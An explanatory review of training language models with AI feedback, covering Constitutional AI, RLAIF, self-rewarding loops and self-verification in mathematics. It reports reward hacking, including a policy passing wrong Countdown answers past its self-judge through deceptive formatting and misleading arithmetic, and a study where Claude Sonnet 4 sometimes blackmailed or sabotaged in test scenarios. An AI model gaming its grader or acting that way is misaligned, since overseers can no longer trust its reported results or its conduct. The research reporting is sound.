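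The assistant first answered the prompt. The software then appended an instruction to criticise that answer, for example by identifying anything harmful, unethical or illegal in it, and, after the critique, an instruction to rewrite the answer without those faults. In one example, a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant first recommended an app. It then criticised this answer as an invasion of privacy and advised against it in the revision. The assistant repeated this process four times per prompt, each time with instructions drawn at random from a set of 16. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, adding the helpful assistant's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts to keep the new model useful.

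The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Large models did about as well when told to rewrite an answer without criticising it first, while small models benefited from the critique. Preference models trained on human labels rated each successive revision as more harmless and less helpful.

This stage trains the model by imitation, with no reward. It matters because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy produces, and the helpful assistant rarely produced harmless ones. After fine-tuning on the revisions, the policy already produced harmless answers fairly often when reinforcement learning began.

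### A model as the harmlessness labeller

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate *feedback model*, usually a pretrained language model, received the conversation, one principle and the two answers as options A and B. One of the 16 principles for this stage was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities that the feedback model assigned to "A" and "B" served as the label.

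This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, all labelled by the model. People still labelled the 135,296 helpfulness comparisons. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on both sets and ran reinforcement learning against it exactly as in RLHF.

Using probabilities as labels affects the size of the reward. If the feedback model puts 70% on A, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when A scores log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points above B. A label of 100% would push the scores apart without limit. Constitutional AI ran into this problem when it let the feedback model reason in writing before choosing, because the model nearly always committed to one option in its reasoning, which drove the probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Constitutional AI therefore limited the labels to between 40% and 60%, which caps the target gap at 0.41 points. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

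Crowdworkers then compared the finished models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, in open-ended conversations. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the constitutional models less harmful than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The constitutional models were almost never evasive.

The test was uneven, however, because Anthropic told these crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, and the human labels used to train the rival model had been collected earlier, without that instruction. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the change probably lowered the rival's scores. The experiment shows that a model can learn from a page of principles a preference that was missing from tens of thousands of older labels. It is much weaker evidence that a model judges harm better than people who have the same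 instructions.

The constitutional reward could also be over-optimised. Policies trained for too long scolded users, or ended most replies to hostile prompts with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The team rewrote some principles to discourage preachy and accusatory answers, and the behaviour improved on informal inspection. One reason for trying the method was that editing a principle is much quicker than relabelling a dataset.

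### Google's comparison of human and model labels

Bai and colleagues mixed human and model labels, so their experiment could not show whether model labels are as good as human ones for the same task. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared the two on summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The policy was the extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2, and the labeller was the large version.

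The labelling prompt contained a description of the task, sometimes worked examples, then the text, two candidate answers and a request for the better one. For most tasks the model first wrote out its reasoning. The software then compared the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", much as in Constitutional AI. On summaries, the best prompt agreed with the human choice 78.0% of the time. Human labellers on the same dataset agreed with one another 73–77% of the time, but the model was tested only on pairs where a person had been confident, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Adding more examples to the prompt mostly lowered agreement, which fell to 69.8% on summaries with eight examples.

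Language models also tend to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To correct for this *position bias*, Lee and colleagues labelled every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results. If the labeller gives the first position 90% both times, each answer averages 50% and the pair counts as a tie, even if one answer is better. The large labeller picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the extra-small one in 56%.

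They trained one reward model on the model's labels and another on the existing human labels, then ran reinforcement learning against each with a KL coefficient of 0.05. Three human raters ranked the resulting answers for each item. In the table, the baseline is the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. The figures in brackets are estimates for answers of equal length, because both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline and raters tend to prefer longer ones.

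| Preferred policy | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| RLHF over baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

RLAIF and RLHF are effectively tied. Length accounted for about half of the apparent gain on summaries for both methods. For harmless dialogue, raters judged each answer separately and found 64% of the baseline's answers harmless, 76% of the RLHF policy's and 88% of the RLAIF policy's. The human labels for both dialogue tasks came from Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers, so the RLHF policy had learned the preferences of a different group from the one that rated it, which may account for some of the 12-point gap.

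The tie is surprising because the reward model trained on human labels predicted held-out human preferences more accurately than the one trained on model labels. It was right 79.3% of the time against 74.2% for summaries, and 76.0% against 67.8% for helpful dialogue. In a separate test of two labelling prompts, raters preferred the policy trained with the less accurate reward model. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is evidently a rough guide to how a reward model will perform once a policy starts optimising against it.

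Combining human and model labels brought no improvement over human labels alone. Model labels cost an estimated $0.06 per comparison, against $0.67 for human labels, at 2023 prices. Both kinds of training also produced a small sign of reward hacking, with stray full stops and spaces at the end of summaries. The researchers removed these before the raters saw the text.

### When the labeller is no larger than the policy

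The labeller in these experiments was much larger than the policy, so Lee and colleagues repeated the summarisation task with an extra-small labeller, the same size as the policy. This labeller agreed with people only 62.7% of the time. Yet raters preferred the resulting policy to the baseline in 68% of comparisons, or 59% after the length correction, the same as the corrected figure for the large labeller. This is probably because many of the small labeller's errors were random, and such errors partly cancel out when a reward model is trained on tens of thousands of labels.

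They also tried removing the reward model. In *direct RLAIF*, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and that rating is the reward. To get a finer score than a whole number, the software takes the probability of each possible rating and computes the average:

s(x,y) = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 10·P(10)

It then rescales the result to the range −1 to 1. If the judge gives scores of 7 and 8 equal probability, the result is 7.5, which becomes a reward of 0.44.

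A reward model is trained on a set of answers, and the policy's answers can drift away from that set. A prompted judge avoids this problem because it needs no such training, but it must run on every answer the policy writes. On summaries, direct RLAIF, which uses the judge's scores as the reward, beat the baseline in 74% of comparisons and the version with a same-size labeller and a reward model in 60%. With summary length held equal, these figures fall to 65% and 56%.

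For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, so this was self-reward with a frozen scorer. The judge scored answers using a few sentences of grading instructions, and raters preferred the policy trained on those scores to the starting policy 66% of the time. The result also depended a little on outside judgement, because the researchers chose which version of each policy to keep partly by reading a dozen of its answers.

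### Where the information comes from

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that people prefer one answer to another with a model's estimate of that probability. Any bias in the estimate passes into training, and the choice of labeller determines what else does.

Training on a stronger model's preferences passes on that model's judgement, but there may be simpler ways to do this. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh et al., 2024) examined the common practice of fine-tuning a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then training it on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The preference stage usually raised win rates by more than ten points. But for every base model tested, fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone worked as well as the two-stage method or better. Most of the benefit credited to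 reinforcement learning had come from access to GPT-4. GPT-4 was also the final judge, which should have favoured the models trained on its preferences, although it may also rate answers higher when they resemble its own, which would favour the models fine-tuned on its answers.

That explanation doesn't apply when the policy labels its own answers. The same weights then write and grade the answers, and the only new input is the grading instructions. Training can still help if the model is more reliable at picking good answers than at writing them. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are good. In 48% of random pairs, one answer is good and the other bad. If the model picks the good one in 80% of those mixed pairs, 54% of the chosen answers are good, and training on them improves the model. If it picks at random, the figure stays at 40%. If it has learned something false that makes it favour bad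 answers, it might pick the good one in only 30% of mixed pairs. The figure then drops to 30%, and training makes the model worse. Sampling more answers won't correct the error, because the same model labels them.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes two sources of information in written principles. The designers' preferences enter through the choice of principles, while the model's understanding of words such as "harmful" comes from its pretraining data. Designers can therefore use a principle to specify which of the things a model understands should count in its judgments, but they can't easily use one to supply knowledge that would take more than a few sentences to state.

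*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can be done by changing the weights of a constitution's criteria. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to break Anthropic's current constitution into 329 separately scored criteria and selected 89 to test. Three open models of 12 to 20 billion parameters each scored and ranked candidate answers, and the researchers estimated a weight for every criterion from these rankings. They then changed some weights by hand and fine-tuned each model on the answers that scored highest under the new weights, without reinforcement learning.

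Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering it on liberal ones moved all three models to the right, including on political topics that were not in the training data. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made them more helpful and more harmful. The models' ability to score answers was the same throughout, so the differences came from the researchers' choice of weights.

Sycophancy needed a different test, since a grader can't tell from a single answer whether the model agrees out of flattery. The grader compared the answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checked whether the substance had changed. Penalising that change made the trained models much less sensitive to users' stated views.

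### Model feedback at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution. The 2022 version was a list of instructions to sample from, while the current one is a long essay that explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues published it as *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), with several Claude models among the credited authors. According to Anthropic, Claude uses it to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses, which can then be used to train later versions of Claude. These rankings are the same kind of label that RLAIF used in 2022, but they are based on a longer set of principles.

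Anthropic introduced a related procedure with Claude 3 in 2024 to shape the model's personality. Amanda Askell of Anthropic, quoted in Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training*, describes it as Constitutional AI without any human data. People write descriptions of the traits they want, and the model then invents questions relevant to each trait, answers them and ranks its own answers by how well they fit. By this account the traits are the only outside signal, although Anthropic has also said that its researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

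People are still involved in the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, states that the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection" and safety tests. OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Lambert points out that a spec of this type describes the intended result of training, whereas Anthropic's original constitution was used in the training itself. A published spec is therefore not evidence that a model grades answers against it during training.

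*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent measurement of what the written text contributes. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time in fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague. The researchers first trained it only on answers to similar scenarios in which it had resisted the temptation, and the rate fell to 15%. Selecting the answers with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at identifying the right behaviour in such situations.

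Training on conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma worked much better. Claude drafted each reply, then rewrote it using the relevant section of the constitution. This training reduced the misbehaviour rate to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. Because this was supervised fine-tuning, it tests the critique-and-revision half of Constitutional AI, not how well the constitution would work as a source of rewards.

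## Self-Rewarding Language Models

In most RLAIF systems the labeller stays the same while the policy improves. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model for both, so each round of training changed both. A frozen reward model is limited by the human comparisons it learned from, but they hoped that a model that got better at answering would also get better at judging, and so produce better training data for its next round.

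### Training the first judge

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" started with Llama 2 70B, a Meta model that had only learned to predict text. It first fine-tuned the model with supervised learning on two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. One set had 3,200 prompts with top-ranked answers, and the other had 1,630 examples of judging answers.

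Open Assistant contains rankings but no critiques or marks out of five, so the team had to make the judging examples. They fine-tuned Llama on the 3,200 answers alone and had this baseline model write a justification and a mark for each ranked answer. They kept only the cases where its marks put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. They also threw out some of the answers marked 4, which was by far the most common mark. Training on both the answers and the judging examples produced M1, the first model in the series.

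The judging examples mattered a great deal. A model trained without them often failed to follow the marking format, and the marks it gave clustered at 4. It produced only 541 usable pairs in its first round of self-reward, against 3,964 for M1, and its successors lagged far behind.

### One prompt through the loop

The rubric is additive. An answer earns one point for being relevant, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for usefully answering the question's basic elements. It earns a fourth for being clear, well organised and written from an AI assistant's point of view, and a fifth for being expert and containing nothing superfluous. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total score.

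The wording of the rubric had a large effect on how well the model's rankings matched human ones. The baseline model ranked pairs of answers in the same order as humans 65.1% of the time with the additive rubric, but only 26.6% of the time with an earlier prompt from another project, which described five levels of quality and asked the model to pick one. With the earlier prompt, the model's rankings also correlated slightly negatively with the human ones.

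A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts by imitating eight examples. Suppose it writes a request for advice on keeping basil alive indoors. M1 samples four answers. It scores each answer three times because its scores vary from one reading to the next, and the software averages them. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Three marks | Average | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
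| A | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 | Preferred |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | None |
| C | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 | None |
| D | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 | Rejected |

Answers A and D become one training pair for DPO. If the best and worst answers have the same average score, the software drops the prompt. DPO uses only which answer scored higher, so this pair would have the same effect on training if D had averaged 3.00.

Training M1 on its 3,964 pairs gave M2. M2 then answered more prompts and scored its own answers, and training on the resulting 6,942 pairs gave M3. The model therefore went through two rounds of self-reward. Yuan and colleagues count three iterations because they include the initial supervised stage.

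The rejected answers were necessary. When the team instead fine-tuned on 11,254 answers that had scored a perfect 5, without any rejected answers, the model was no better than the baseline.

### Results

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| M2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| M3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

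In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. M3 had a higher win rate than Claude 2 (17.19%), Gemini Pro (16.85%) and a 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%). In GPT-4's direct comparisons of models in the series, M3 beat M2 in 47.7% of cases, lost in 12.5% and tied in the rest.

The rise in agreement with human rankings is the more novel result, because the model got better at judging without seeing any new judging examples. But the rise was small. Two rounds of self-reward added three points, while the supervised judging examples had raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. The test also used answers that people wrote for Open Assistant, so it did not measure how accurately the model judges its own answers. Those are the answers it scores during training, and they were getting longer and changing in style.

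The gains were uneven across subjects. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of ten, the average for writing, humanities and similar categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10 between M1 and M3, while the average for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17. The AlpacaEval win rate on mathematics and logic did not improve. Yuan and colleagues think the method mostly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge. M3 scored below M1 on seven of nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, though they describe performance on these tests as roughly maintained. The largest drop was on a set of easier school science questions, from 78.1% to 72.4%.

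*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of its reasoning instead of giving the whole answer one score.

### How much of the gain was length?

M3's answers were 2.3 times as long as M1's. A judge with even a slight bias toward long answers will tend to pick a longer one as the winner of each pair. Training on those pairs makes the policy write longer answers, and the next round starts from there. GPT-4 has the same bias, so a benchmark that uses it as the judge also rewards the added length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may account for some of the gain. They also did their own blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts and found the same trend as GPT-4. But the length corrections in Google's RLAIF experiments showed that people prefer longer answers too, so this check doesn't settle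 how much of the gain came from length.

AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. Yuan and colleagues don't report it for their models. The correction is large for some of the models that M3 beat. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists Claude 2 at 17.19% before the correction and 28.15% after, and the 2023 GPT-4 at 15.76% before and 30.18% after. M3's higher raw win rate is therefore poor evidence that its answers were better than theirs.

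As a baseline for their own method, Chen and colleagues also ran a loop much like Yuan's on two smaller models and reported both measures.

| Starting model | Raw win rate, before and after two rounds | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 10.71% → 17.89% | 12.69% → 14.14% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.50% → 22.42% | 18.20% → 21.80% |

The length-controlled gain was about a fifth of the raw gain for Zephyr and about half for Llama 3. If the 70-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, length would explain roughly half or more of its apparent improvement. This is a rough guess, because the Zephyr and Llama 3 models were much smaller and weren't trained on examples of judging.

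A model that judges its own answers can improve without writing longer ones. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reran the method on Llama 3 8B with light controls on length, including a 2,500-character cap on preferred answers in the first round. Over four rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 25.5% to 35.5%, while the average answer stayed close to 2,000 characters. GPT-4 was again the judge, so the win rate measures improvement by GPT-4's standards.

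### What people still supplied

Self-reward removes human labels from the training loop, but Yuan's system still depended on human work in several other ways. People wrote the 3,200 example answers, and human rankings decided which judging examples M1 learned from. The researchers also wrote the rubric and chose it over alternatives because its scores agreed better with human rankings. Llama 2-Chat, which supplied the prompts, had been trained with RLHF on more than a million human annotations.

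Claude 2 was another outside influence on training. The team saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare its answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous copy, to decide when to stop training. This check would have ended the round if the policy had begun to exploit its own judge in a way that Claude 2 could detect. The experiment is therefore only limited evidence about what happens when training relies solely on a model's own scores.

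A later rerun suggests that the human examples were important. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) applied Yuan's method to Qwen3-8B, a newer and much stronger model, without either set of seed examples. The length-controlled win rate fell slightly, from 52.37% to 51.29%. This comparison may somewhat understate how well Yuan's method works, because Ou and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own and Qwen3-8B had less room to improve.

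### What the KL constraint does here

The loop trains with DPO, so the KL constraint comes only from the reference policy and β, which is 0.1 here. DPO's implied reward gives the preferred answer a 73% chance of beating the rejected one when β times the difference between their log-ratios is 1. At this β, the difference must be 10, so the policy must raise the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. If the whole change came from the preferred answer and that answer had 300 tokens, each token would on average become only about 3% more likely.

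The loss also keeps changing the policy for as long as training continues, because each pair has a fixed label, like the 100% labels that Constitutional AI had to avoid. In practice, the low learning rate, the limited number of pairs and the checks by Claude 2 did much to keep the policy close to its starting point.

M2 started from M1's weights and M3 from M2's, but Yuan and colleagues don't say which model served as the reference. DPO normally uses the model that the round starts from. If they followed that convention, the reference changed each round and nothing limited the total distance from M1. Chen and colleagues say they use the previous round's policy as the reference.

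### Meta-Rewarding: training the judge

Yuan's method trains the model to answer but not to judge, so any improvement in judging is incidental. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* argues that this is why the method's gains tend to level off after a few rounds, and adds a third role for the same model, which it calls the *meta-judge*.

The model writes seven answers to each prompt and scores each answer 11 times. For the answer whose scores vary most, the meta-judge compares the judgments in pairs and picks the one that applied the rubric more accurately. These choices are used to rate each judgment, and the best- and worst-rated judgments form a DPO pair that trains the model to judge. This training ran alongside the usual training on answers in the first two of four rounds.

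To limit answer length, the method takes the shortest of the answers scored near the top as the preferred one and the longest of those scored near the bottom as the rejected one. Turning this rule off in the last round of the plain self-rewarding run raised the raw win rate and lowered the length-controlled win rate, each by less than a percentage point.

The length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with a rise to 35.5% under the plain method. An initial round of supervised training on Yuan's judging examples accounted for about 2.5 points of each gain. The two runs used different length settings, so training the judge may not explain the whole 3.9-point difference.

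The judge probably learned nothing lasting about human preferences. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 63.2% before the first round to 66.6% after the second, then fell to 63.0% after the fourth. The meta-judge, which judged the judge's judgments, also became biased toward high marks. When two judgments gave different marks, it chose the one with the higher mark 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge learned from this to give higher marks, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from very good ones. Adding the meta-judge only moved the problem from the judge to the meta-judge, since nothing outside the model corrected the meta-judge.

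### CREAM: labels that change between rounds

When two answers are about equally good, the loop still labels one as better and trains the model on that label as if it were certain. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *CREAM* that the effect of these arbitrary labels accumulates over the rounds, especially in small models. They tested this on Llama 2 7B and a Llama 3 model of similar size. Because models of this size were poor at scoring answers with a rubric, they instead computed the reward as the logarithm of the ratio between the current policy's probability for an answer and the initial model's.

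CREAM ranks the same five answers twice, once with the current model and once with the model from the previous round. If the two models agree on the order of eight of the ten possible pairs, the consistency rate C is 0.8. CREAM averages C over all prompts and trains with a weight of C on "the best answer beats the worst" and a weight of 1 − C on the reverse. With an average C of 0.8, the loss is lowest when the gap in DPO's implied reward between the best and worst answers is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and a larger gap increases the loss.

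The table gives average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and knowledge after two rounds.

| Training method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 49.35 | 80.24 |
| Plain self-rewarding | 40.08 | 80.71 |
| With an added penalty | 48.08 | 81.81 |
| CREAM | 50.51 | 83.37 |
| External reward model | 59.35 | 82.12 |

Plain self-rewarding lowered Llama 2's score by nine points. The added penalty, which Wang and colleagues label "KL", applies to the difference between the two answers' probability ratios to the reference, so it is not strictly a KL divergence. It prevented most of the drop. CREAM prevented all of it, but raised Llama 2 only about a point above its starting score. Using the external reward model, which also had access to the correct answers, added ten points. This suggests that Llama 2 mainly lacked accurate judgment, which making the labels less confident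 could not supply.

In the plain self-rewarding loop on Llama 3, successive models disagreed more often than they agreed about which of two answers was better. CREAM raised the consistency rate between the last two models from 0.46 to 0.92. Consistent judgments can still be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every round, and CREAM's judgments matched the correct order at most about 70% of the time.

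### DICE: reading the reward from the policy

Scores out of five are coarse, and once most answers are good, nearly all of them get a 4 or 5. Chen and colleagues' method, DICE, instead takes a model already trained with DPO and scores its answers with DPO's implicit reward, β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). This gives every answer a precise score without a grading prompt.

The implicit reward mostly reflects what the model learned in the first DPO round. If that round reached the exact optimum for some reward r, the log-ratio would recover r up to a constant. A second round, with the first round's model as the new reference, would then apply r again, which is equivalent to a single round with half the β. Any new benefit must come from applying the learned preferences to new answers, which can still help because real training is far from the optimum. The implicit reward was also better suited to scoring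 the model's own answers than an ordinary reward model trained on the same preference data, agreeing with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time compared with 62.4%.

The raw log-ratio was severely biased toward longer answers, and the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to length and adjust it until the two groups have almost the same average length. Without the penalty, one round on Zephyr using only the model's own pairs raised the raw win rate by 4.7 points but the length-controlled rate by only 0.6. With the penalty, the length-controlled rate rose by 6.2 points.

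The full method also fills half of each round's training set with pairs from the original preference data to prevent forgetting. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose by 8.02 points for Zephyr and 9.35 for Llama 3. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds.

### SERL: judging during training

All these methods train the policy on large batches of pairs collected in advance, whereas SERL collects answers and judgments continuously. At each step, Qwen3-8B writes four answers to a prompt and compares every pair four times, with the order swapped in half the comparisons. An answer's reward is based on its share of wins. The model also receives a reward for each verdict that agrees with the overall ranking and a penalty for each that does not. A version of GRPO trains answering and judging in the same update.

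SERL counts only comparisons between answers whose lengths are within about 20% of each other, and gives more credit to a winner that is shorter than its rival. Summaries averaged near 600 tokens with these rules, but grew past 1,000 within a few iterations without them. Online training evidently makes the length problem appear sooner.

The length-controlled win rate rose from 52.37% to 59.90% after a few dozen steps. Without the reward for consistent verdicts, it was 54.50%. As in CREAM, that reward measures only whether the model's verdicts are consistent with each other. Ou and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty, arguing that models trained for long reasoning can end up far from their starting point anyway. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective keeps the policy near the original model, and such a short run is a weak test of whether that constraint is needed.

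### Work from 2026

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyze repeated self-reward mathematically. They model each round as a KL-constrained update that uses the latest policy as its reference and rewards an answer by the log-probability that policy gives it. They prove that a single round can fail with any algorithm if the starting model spreads its probability too thinly, but that the influence of a poor start fades exponentially over further rounds.

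Each round in this model raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales, which follows from the formula for the KL-constrained optimum. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 0.60 against a single rival at 0.40 rises to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96, whether or not it is correct. Fu and colleagues define failure as giving the model's own most likely answer a probability of one half or less, so their guarantee concerns confidence and consistency. It does not cover Yuan's rubric, where the judge can mark down an answer that has a high probability under the policy.

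*Grad2Reward* (2026) reports more encouraging results for small judges than CREAM did. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on open-ended questions in medicine, science and research, and compared several judges, the largest with 30 billion parameters. The model performed almost as well on all four benchmarks when it was trained with itself as the judge as when it was trained with the larger judges.

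## A frozen copy as judge of its own mathematics

People can disagree about whether advice on growing basil is good, so tests of rubric-based self-reward rely on another opinion, usually GPT-4's. In mathematics, a program can often check whether an answer is correct. Researchers can therefore train a model on its own scores, keep the correct answers out of training, and compare the scores with those answers afterwards.

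In *RLSR* (reinforcement learning from self-reward), Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used a frozen copy of Qwen 2.5 7B to judge a second copy's mathematical answers. The frozen copy marks each answer right or wrong without a reference solution, and the second copy trains on those marks. This can only work if the model can check answers that it would usually fail to find.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

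Simonds and colleagues used Countdown puzzles and integrals. In Countdown, the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Given 4, 7, 8 and 25 and a target of 85, one solution is 4 × 25 − 8 − 7. Finding it means searching up to 7,680 arrangements of numbers, operations and brackets, but checking it takes only three small calculations and a look at which numbers appear. Integrals are similar, because differentiating a proposed answer is routine even when finding it took an unusual substitution.

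Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, put a number on this difference, which they call the *generation-verification gap*. They give each of the model's answers a weight w that depends on the verifier's score, and measure how far the weighted average quality exceeds the plain average. If u is the true quality of an answer, then

gap = E[w·u] / E[w] − E[u] = Cov(w, u) / E[w]

The gap is therefore positive whenever the weights have even a weak positive correlation with true quality. Suppose a model solves 30% of its problems, and as a judge it accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then 79% of the answers it accepts are right, so the gap is 49 points.

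A model may be unable to check answers that are easy to check in theory. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, Song and colleagues found that only the largest models benefited usefully from filtering their answers by their own verdicts. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points, while the versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing. Smaller models did benefit from checking their own answers in school mathematics, perhaps because their pretraining data contained far more examples of people checking mathematics than checking Sudoku.

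Trivia questions showed almost no gap at any size. A model that has never learned a fact has nothing to check an answer against.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, separate three kinds of gap between recognising a good answer and producing one. The computational kind goes back to the P versus NP question in computer science, which asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. In the aesthetic kind, someone can recognise better writing than they can produce. To study the factual kind, they taught invented facts to eight open models, which learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. With enough exposure, most of them could do both, which closed the gap. This fits the trivia result, since these models judged alternatives that someone else supplied, whereas Song's judged their own mistakes, which they already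 found plausible.

When Davidson and colleagues then changed a fact, the models gave the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. A model that judged this way would reward out-of-date answers.

### Four judge prompts for Countdown

Simonds and colleagues tried four prompts for the Countdown judge, and the policy learned to exploit the judge under the three less explicit ones. With the most explicit prompt, training produced a gain of about 20%, matching a run that used a formal checker.

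The policy got wrong answers past the judge with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations. As an invented example, suppose the target in the puzzle above were 86. The policy could output 4 × 25 = 100, then 100 − 8 = 92, then 92 − 7 = 86, and end with a statement that the target has been reached. The last result should be 85, but a judge that checks for a tidy derivation ending in the target would pass it.

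The formal checker also exposed the three bad prompts. Without it, a researcher would have seen the reward rise and had no easy way to tell real progress from exploitation. The experiment shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can supply a good training signal for this task, but someone had to find the right prompt, which would be much harder in a field without a checker.

### Integrals and noisy marks

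The judge's error rate on integrals was near 10%. The trained policy scored 43%, 8% above the base model, on problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest. Another version of Qwen 2.5 7B, distilled from a DeepSeek model, scored high enough after self-reward training to qualify for the contest.

Training can succeed despite wrong marks if the errors are random. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The average reward is then 0.9 for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong one, a difference of 0.8, compared with 1 under a perfect judge. In the formula for the KL-constrained optimum, the odds of a right answer therefore grow by a factor of exp(0.8/β) instead of exp(1/β). Increasing β by a quarter under a perfect judge would have the same effect. With β = 1, a right answer that starts at a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.60, compared with 0.64 under perfect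 marking.

Systematic errors are much more dangerous than random ones, even at the same rate. Suppose the judge always accepts one particular kind of mistake, which appears in a tenth of the wrong answers, and rejects all the others. Answers with that mistake get a reward of 1 every time, more than the 0.9 that right answers average, so training favours them most. The positive correlation that Song's result requires holds at the start, but it weakens as these answers become more common and can eventually reverse, which an error rate measured before training would not reveal.

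The integration policy eventually stopped improving. Simonds and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which stayed the same while the policy got better. Song and colleagues provide indirect support. They found that with a fixed verifier, the gap shrinks as the generator gets stronger and its errors become harder to spot.

Updating the judge may not be enough to fix this. Even when the latest model served as the judge in each round, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models also became less likely to find even one right answer in many attempts at the same question, so training had removed some rare but correct solutions.

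### Judges that accept convincing mistakes

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that self-judging can fail badly on school mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, judged its own answers, and trained with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected ones. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. This inflation disappeared when Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded exact matches with the known answers.

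Simple bookkeeping shows when such a gap can open. If a is the policy's accuracy, m the share of right answers that the judge rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

pass rate = a·(1 − m) + (1 − a)·f

Subtracting the accuracy a gives how much the judge overstates it, (1 − a)·f − a·m, which can never exceed 1 − a. The judge can therefore overstate an accurate policy's accuracy only slightly. When the model could reason at length and started at 84% accuracy, the judge overstated its accuracy by only 9 points.

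Suppressing the reasoning made the policy much weaker than it needed to be, so the 74-point gap is close to a worst case. But the problem also appeared in ordinary programming tasks without any training. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model picked the best of 16 programs it had written, its approval rate exceeded the true pass rate by 59 points, compared with 20 points for a single program.

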